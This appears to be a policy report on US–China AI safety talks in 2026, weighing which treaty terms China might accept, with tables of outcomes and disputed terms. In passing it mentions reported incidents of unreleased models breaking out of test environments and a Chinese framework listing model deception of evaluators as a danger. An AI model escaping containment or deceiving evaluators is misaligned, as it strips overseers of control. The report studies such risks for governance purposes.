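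Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The article mentions neither testing nor any agreement on AI.

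It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. Neither Xinhua's report of the summit nor Reuters' report of Bessent's television interview the next day mentions a session, although Bessent was listing the trip's achievements. Officials may have met quietly on the sidelines, but neither report mentions any results.

The new American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day the leaders met. Beijing had protested through its ministries, but it did not call off the summit or publicly withdraw from the dialogue. In 2024, by contrast, it had suspended nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. It evidently wanted the summit to go ahead, though perhaps more for trade than for AI.

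Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. The closest thing in the Chinese account is Xi's sentence about human control, which does not mention the armed forces. Bessent may have been describing a private understanding, or he may have applied a general phrase to the military.

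His descriptions also differ. In the interview he spoke first of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and finally said that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved. The first wording would require a person to take part whenever a drone chose a target, while the last would let a commander order an attack and leave every later decision to machines. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. An army with that aim could accept the last wording much more easily than the first.

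In 2024 both governments published the same sentence about nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement covers more kinds of military action, but the only public evidence for it is Bessent's account. He also said it had "nothing to do with competition", so even by his account it limits how armies use AI, not how capable AI may become.

In Shenzhen, Trump was more cautious about AI than his earlier remarks suggest. He called it "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" and said "we have to watch it". But VOA also quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. That is a clearer refusal of binding international limits than any official Chinese statement about the talks.

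### How far up the ladder the talks have reached

The table places the results of the talks on the ladder of commitments set out at the beginning.

| Result | Rung | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Dialogue | A second round |
| Nuclear statement in Lima, November 2024 | Principle | Any means of checking, or any limit on AI's abilities |
| Dialogue agreed in Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue | Published results |
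| Incident channel agreed in Washington | Incident reporting, once it works | A threshold, staff and a duty to report |
| Exchange of testing practices, November 2026 | Dialogue | Chinese confirmation |
| Xi's call for human control in Shenzhen | Principle | American endorsement |
| People involved in military decisions | Principle | A written text |

In two and a half years, the US and Chinese governments have not agreed on any pacing, training cap or prohibition. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. That explanation applies to both sides, because a country afraid of losing its lead has as much reason to avoid limits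 as a rival that expects to overtake it.

### The offer that China has not had to answer

No American text or speech from these talks offers China a limit that would bind both countries. Amodei wanted cooperation on pacing, but he runs a company and could not make promises for Washington, including that it would restrain American developers. The American president rejected his proposal within two days. Someone may have proposed a mutual cap in private, but if not, China has not yet had to respond to one. The objection that China would refuse a fair and mutual limit is a prediction that the talks so far have not tested.

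The proposals and talks have tested Beijing's willingness to take some steps that are easier than accepting binding limits. Within days, Beijing accepted an American proposal for a dialogue and an incident channel, and it kept talking while Washington tightened the chip controls. It therefore probably doesn't regard all discussion of AI risk as an American trap. But a government that wanted to win the AI race could have taken the same steps, and might have learned something about American plans by doing so.

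Beijing has not proposed a binding treaty on superintelligence, and that may be the most telling evidence on the Chinese side. With Trump publicly opposed to any international control of AI, China could have proposed one, confident that Washington would reject it and take the blame. It did something similar with its proposed treaty on space weapons, when the United States opposed new limits there. That it has not done so with AI is some evidence against the idea that China is eager for limits and only waiting for a partner.

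Beijing's restraint has other possible explanations. Chinese leaders may not have settled their own view of superintelligence, or may have feared that other governments would take a proposal seriously and hold China to it. Alibaba and Zhipu would not have welcomed a proposal. Xi also had reason to avoid embarrassing Trump while the two were negotiating over tariffs, Taiwan and Iran.

An American offer is possible. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting until 2027. One representative cannot make China an offer, but Beijing would have to respond if Congress passed a ban that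 took effect only once China adopted the same one.

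## Which terms analysts think China would accept or refuse

Nobody has offered Beijing a binding limit, so analysts have to infer its answer from speeches, plans and past treaties. Their predictions differ partly because they have different offers in mind.

### The case for willingness

MIRI makes the most hopeful case, in its memo of Chinese statements. It explains its selection in one sentence, which says the memo compiles statements by the government and prominent figures "demonstrating their desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". It does not say where it searched or what it rejected. Of the twelve entries in the July 2026 version, seven quote Chinese leaders, ministries or declarations that China endorsed. The other five concern scholars and their association, CnAISDA, and four of those include Zeng Yi.

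Collecting statements by this rule will produce encouraging ones, whatever the balance of opinion in Beijing. MIRI quotes Ding Xuexiang on "reckless competition" but leaves out his comparison of safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate. It quotes the Foreign Ministry's 2023 initiative on a UN institution but not its complaint about technological barriers. It has no entry for the five-year plan, Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence, or any Chinese writer who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

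Some of the evidence MIRI left out would have strengthened its case, including the Venice statement, which contains the scientists' strongest request, and Zeng's *People's Daily* interview about slowing down. The scholars' remarks it did include are often milder. Xue Lan complains that existing agreements on AI are fragmented, and Xiao Qian appeals for trust between the two countries.

In July, MIRI introduced Xi's Shanghai speech as a warning that AI could escape human control. MIRI removed that description from the 13 October version but kept the quotation, in which Xi asks for measures to "forestall loss of control". The correction is small but fair, since Xi did not say how likely he thought the danger was.

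MIRI claims only that China has signalled a willingness "to engage on global AI governance", and the record supports that. No official quoted in its memo says that Beijing would accept a halt.

### What MIRI's draft treaty would require

A halt is what MIRI wants, and in November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China. People could go on using the AI they already have, but Beijing would have to do four things:

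1. Stop all training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
2. Move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities that monitors can check.
3. Outlaw research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify.
4. Help to stop countries outside the treaty from building what it forbids.

The limit is set as low as 16 chips so that a cheat who stayed below it could not finish a forbidden run in any useful time. At a third of their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need about six years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

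The training cap would be low for China, since ChinaTalk's estimate for the largest published Chinese model is about twenty times higher. Both countries would have to stop scaling up immediately, and the United States would keep its stronger models. A high cap might attract Beijing by giving China a chance to catch up, but this cap would offer no such chance. China's leaders would have to sign because they feared the technology itself or expected the United States to win the race.

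The research ban would be even harder to accept, since American laboratories would keep the unpublished methods they already know. The monitoring would also reach far beyond the leading laboratories. A hospital group or university with three standard eight-chip servers would be over the limit, even if it only ran existing models. Monitors could treat such users lightly but would still have to check them.

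The draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. Its requirements are also much more specific than anything in the Chinese statements it is meant to build on, so the memo provides little evidence about the treaty's chances.

### Pressure through trade

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, expect Beijing to bargain. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) begins with the incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments and the calls by American AI executives to slow down. They argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the deal must be mutual, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get one.

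Even if Beijing objects to second place, a threat may not be necessary, because Washington could offer better terms. A threat is necessary only if Beijing would also refuse equal terms, perhaps because it expected to overtake the United States or did not believe in the danger. That is plausible, but it is a separate claim about what China wants.

Katzke and Futerman's example payoffs show how a threat to cut trade could work. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. In the prisoner's dilemma version, a country that races alone gets 12, so China would break the deal even if it trusted the Americans completely. If lost trade took 5 points from China's payoff for racing alone, that payoff would fall to 7, and China would do better to hold back whenever it put the chance of American restraint above one in four. But if Beijing doubted the threat, the expected loss would shrink.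 Holding back would then be better than racing alone only if Beijing saw more than a 40% chance that Washington would carry out the threat.

Beijing has good reasons to doubt it. Trump and Xi have a truce in which China keeps supplying rare earths, which are used in missiles, drones and much else, in return for lower tariffs. Kyle Chan told NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that Washington "has to tread carefully" now that Beijing can retaliate by restricting them. He added that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. A trade cut meant to slow Chinese AI could therefore slow American AI too, which would suit people who want both countries to slow down but not an administration that wants to win.

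The United States also has to threaten China for breaking a limit that both countries share. If Washington let its own laboratories carry on, it would be punishing China for doing what Americans do. Trump refuses to restrict those laboratories, so Goldstein and Salib's proposal would require a change in American policy.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, is more confident in American leverage, as the title of Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* shows. But he also reports telling a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One unnamed person's remark proves little about policy, but it suggests that some people in Beijing associate arms control with the Soviet Union's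 defeat.

A trade threat would add to that suspicion. In *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke describes the fear, voiced by an account linked to state television, that safety talks are another attempt to contain China. She notes that Xi objected in July to "overstretching the national security concept". Contrary to Goldstein and Salib, she advises keeping AI safety separate from the economic contest, because existential risks "can't become bargaining chips".

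Under threat, Beijing promised in 2015 to stop commercial hacking, but it kept that promise for a year or two at most. Money worked better on ozone, where China joined after rich countries created a fund. Pressure might therefore get China to sign an AI limit, but a ban on superintelligence would require it to keep complying through later disputes over Taiwan or tariffs. Washington could partly answer the charge that the limit is meant to contain China by adopting it at home first, then threatening trade measures against any country that refused to match it.

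### The sceptics

Most sceptical forecasts are narrower than their headlines. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). He calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing will not risk after years of narrowing the gap. His first objection is to who designs the pause, so a fairer design might address it. His second would apply to any pause, but it assumes that a pause would make China lose ground, which a high cap would not do.

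Chan's objection is harder to meet with better terms. In *China is scared of AI*, a New York Times essay, Chan (2026) asks why the Chinese would agree to slow down if they see no crisis coming. He writes that Chinese companies also work on recursive self-improvement, but think takeoff is a long way off because they have little computing power and are progressing more slowly. Policymakers seem to agree. On this view, Beijing would see even a perfectly equal cap as a burden with no benefit.

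A remark by Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, fits Chan's explanation. The Singapore newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao* (2026), in *既要防失控又不愿落后* ("Wary of losing control, unwilling to fall behind"), reports him saying that American companies may have sensed risks that Chinese developers have not yet noticed. Chinese companies might have to come closer to the American level before they understood those risks. If so, Beijing would become more willing to accept limits as its laboratories advanced. But it would also have more reason to continue, because a country that has nearly caught up gives up more by stopping.

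Chan may underrate how much official opinion has already moved. In the same week as his essay, the standards committee TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee warns that AI may improve itself at a speed and in a direction beyond human control, and it lists models deceiving their evaluators or breaking out of test environments as dangers. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI concluded that Amodei and the Chinese government have "more common ground" than people assume, according to The News International. But they may still disagree about how near these dangers are, and Chan's argument depends on timing.

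Chris McGuire argues that China is close enough to hope to catch up, whereas Chan says its leaders think the dangerous stage is distant. Either view could lead them to refuse a limit. Evidence about the danger might persuade leaders who think it is distant, while those who hope to catch up might need better terms. McGuire told a panel, VOA reports, that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

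Other forecasters expect cooperation short of a slowdown. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The full title of the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advises against counting the two leaders out. Huw Roberts, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told *Lianhe Zaobao* that a successful summit might produce only a hotline or regular talks. He would watch whether the two countries could later agree on what counts as AI being "out of control".

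The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged both governments to discuss pacing in their September dialogue. The summit's published results do not mention pacing. This supports the more cautious forecasts and the sceptics' view of the present relationship, but it is weaker evidence about Beijing's position because Trump had already rejected the idea.

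### Zilan Qian on American anxiety

Some of the fear that China would exploit a limit comes from exaggerating what China could do with one. Qian calls this exaggeration the "but China" bundle, a set of six perceptions that China is catching up or winning. Three concern AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data) and three concern its outputs (sales, the use of open-weight models, and adoption across the economy). She argues that people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful abilities, and single examples for the general picture.

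Of every 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, although some stars, such as Tencent's Yao Shunyu, have gone home. Qian puts salaries at Chinese laboratories at roughly an eighth of the American level. Chinese accounts for only about 1.1% of web content, so laboratories in both countries first train their models on much the same, mostly Western, internet, despite the belief that a surveillance state must have more data to train on.

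The later stage of training needs specialised material. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that this stage will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. China's industry for producing this material is young, and Chinese laboratories still buy some of theirs.

She concludes that "but China" is more a psychological problem than one of capability. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. But if nobody will say how large a lead is enough, no lead will ever be enough, and "get ahead first" becomes a standing reason to do nothing. For China, the same attitude would mean permanent second place, which Goldstein and Salib think it will refuse.

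Qian discusses whether the United States can safely slow down, and leaves open whether China would sign or comply. Her argument is still relevant to the compliance objection because it implies that wrongly trusting China to comply would do less harm. If Chinese laboratories depend on scarce chips and on following American models, a Chinese violation would take longer to become dangerous, and inspectors would have more time to find it.

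However, Qian dismisses each advantage only within what she calls the "pacing window", the period of a temporary slowdown. Electricity, talent and domestic chips could matter much more over the 10 or 20 years that a ban might have to last. An average lag of about seven months is also a small margin if a single secret project could be decisive.

### Liu Chong's graded system

Liu Chong directs the centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security. Newspim (2026), a South Korean news agency, described his proposal on 30 September, citing the South China Morning Post. Liu wants the two countries to begin with a shared understanding of new risks and build trust from there. He thinks AI changes too fast for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous, so he proposes adjusting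 the strength of the response as the risk changes instead of setting abstract "red lines".

Governments, companies and researchers would need common terms for this to work. Liu gives examples of the questions that they would have to answer together:

- How much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous autonomy?
- Which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident?
- At what point should growing risk lead developers to slow or stop training?

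The last question matters most for superintelligence. In the speeches discussed so far, no leader raises the idea of stopping a training run, but Liu treats it as a normal subject for negotiation. His views are weak evidence of what the leadership wants because he is a think tank expert, not a minister. Still, CICIR is close to the security services, so he is unlikely to have proposed something the ministry considered unthinkable.

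Liu's system would be easier to negotiate than a fixed cap because neither country would have to decide today how much computing power is too much, and China would not have to accept a number chosen when it was behind. The system would also suit Chinese regulators, who prefer to step in when a concrete risk appears. Liu adds that the two countries would not have to adopt the same industrial policy or share core technology and model parameters.

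The same flexibility makes the system harder to enforce. Inspectors can check a FLOP limit by counting chips and hours, but someone has to test a model to know whether it has become dangerously autonomous, possibly while it is still in training. Testing requires more access to laboratories than a cap does, and Liu offers less access. Each government could also apply the common terms to its own companies and find, honestly or not, that they had not reached the next grade.

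Another difficulty is that developers can train models faster than governments meet. Sixty days separated the New York talks of 20 September from the Shenzhen summit. At the efficiency assumed earlier, the Colossus 2 data centre could have finished seven training runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. A graded system would need technical staff with authority to act between meetings, or the response would always concern the previous model.

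Chinese officials are also more familiar with fixed numbers than Liu's argument might suggest. A little over two weeks later, the Commerce Ministry put a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in its draft export rules. The two approaches could be combined, with a number that triggers testing and grades that determine what follows.

Liu's remaining conditions are aimed at the United States. He wants American companies to disclose risks first because many of their best models are closed, and he objects to a few leading firms deciding how the world governs AI. His reason for demanding disclosure would also apply to Alibaba, which kept its newest flagship model closed. Thorbecke cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of the ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year.

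He also wants to separate risk management from technological competition, so that risk management continues even if competition worsens. This concession implies that China could work with the United States on dangerous AI while American chip controls stayed in force.

### What other Chinese writers would add

Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, is more open to fixed limits than her colleague. In HK01's *中美AI博弈* (2026) ("The US-China AI contest"), she writes that healthy competition would have a multilateral framework to "cap" its intensity or draw "red lines". She may mean capping hostile measures more than computing power. She also insists that rivals compete through innovation without cutting each other's supply chains, which in practice means ending chip controls, or at least adding no new ones. She and her colleague differ on both points, and neither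 is stating a settled position.

A Chinese scholar quoted by AI Safety in China sets conditions that would conflict with MIRI's draft. She accepts cooperation on cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command, with early warning and incident reports. But she warns against using AI security as an excuse to treat everything as a security matter, including civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services and the movement of scientists. She also wants developing countries included, so that a few technological powers do not form a closed club.

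Zheng Youde, a legal scholar, accepts that the summer's incidents turned loss of control from an abstract worry into something people can observe. In Yicai's *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (2026) ("How China and the United States can cooperate to prevent AI 'loss of control'"), he separates what has happened, what might happen and what governments should do about it. He argues that a model's escape from a test environment is a fact but does not justify suspending all research. He finds it odd that the American companies warning about the risk have kept developing their models. To show what restrictions might cost, he cites a World Trade Organization simulation in which AI raises global output by 12% to 13% by 2040, given supportive policies.

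Zheng would keep model weights, trade secrets and sensitive training data out of any cooperation. Outsiders could still count chips and perhaps test a finished model, but they could not examine one in training. Chinese law does not currently provide such access. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that the new TC260 framework recommends, but does not require, that developers check safety during training. Regulators can inspect training data and algorithms behind public services. Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators a right to stay inside American companies' laboratories, but China gives them no such right.

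Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore told *Lianhe Zaobao* that mutual checks are possible only if rules depend on what a model can do, not on which country made it, with equal duties and independent verification for both sides. Xin Qiang of Fudan University makes a similar demand in Global Times' *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, where he says that governance must not "lock in existing technological advantages". Equal rules can still have unequal effects, because a limit on capability would stop the leader first, while a ban on larger training runs might keep the follower behind.

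Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (苏若林、贾开, 2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University doubt that nuclear treaties are the right model for AI. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), they argue that the comparison hides real differences between the technologies and leads people to treat AI as a Cold War-style contest between two powers, ignoring everyone else. Their warning applies both to Americans who hope to copy arms control and to Chinese officials who would reject an AI cap because they reject warhead limits.

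The next step might be smaller than any of these proposals. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, wrote in Caixin on 24 November 2026 that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, "What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"). Such duties would fit China's existing approval procedure but, like that procedure, would not cover models that companies keep for their own use.

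### The terms in dispute

The analysts are mostly arguing about six terms, and the evidence for what China would do about each is uneven.

| Possible term | Who thinks it necessary or acceptable to China | Who doubts it or would refuse it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal caps | Goldstein and Salib; Chesterman, for rules based on ability | Su of Omdia, if American firms design them; Chan, while Beijing sees no crisis | China refuses warhead talks while it has fewer warheads, but it signed the test ban from behind |
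| Fixed red lines | Li, in general terms; the Chinese signatories in Beijing and Venice | Liu prefers graded responses | The Commerce Ministry's draft export rules contain a fixed FLOP threshold |
| Access to chips | Li, who opposes cutting supply chains | Liu would manage risks without it; Amodei and the US government would keep the controls | Beijing protests at each new rule, yet it kept H200s out and went on talking |
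| A UN forum | Xi and Li Qiang; the scholar in AI Safety in China wants developing countries included | Trump opposes "globalist regulation" | Chinese texts have asked for it since 2023, but Beijing accepted a bilateral dialogue |
| Foreign inspection | MIRI requires it; Chesterman, if it applies equally | Zheng excludes weights, trade secrets and sensitive data | China admits inspectors to chemical factories but keeps its warhead numbers secret |
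| Exemption for ordinary AI | Zheng and the same scholar; MIRI would keep existing uses, under monitoring | Nobody here opposes it, but they would draw the line in different places | AI Plus depends on spreading general-purpose models through the economy |
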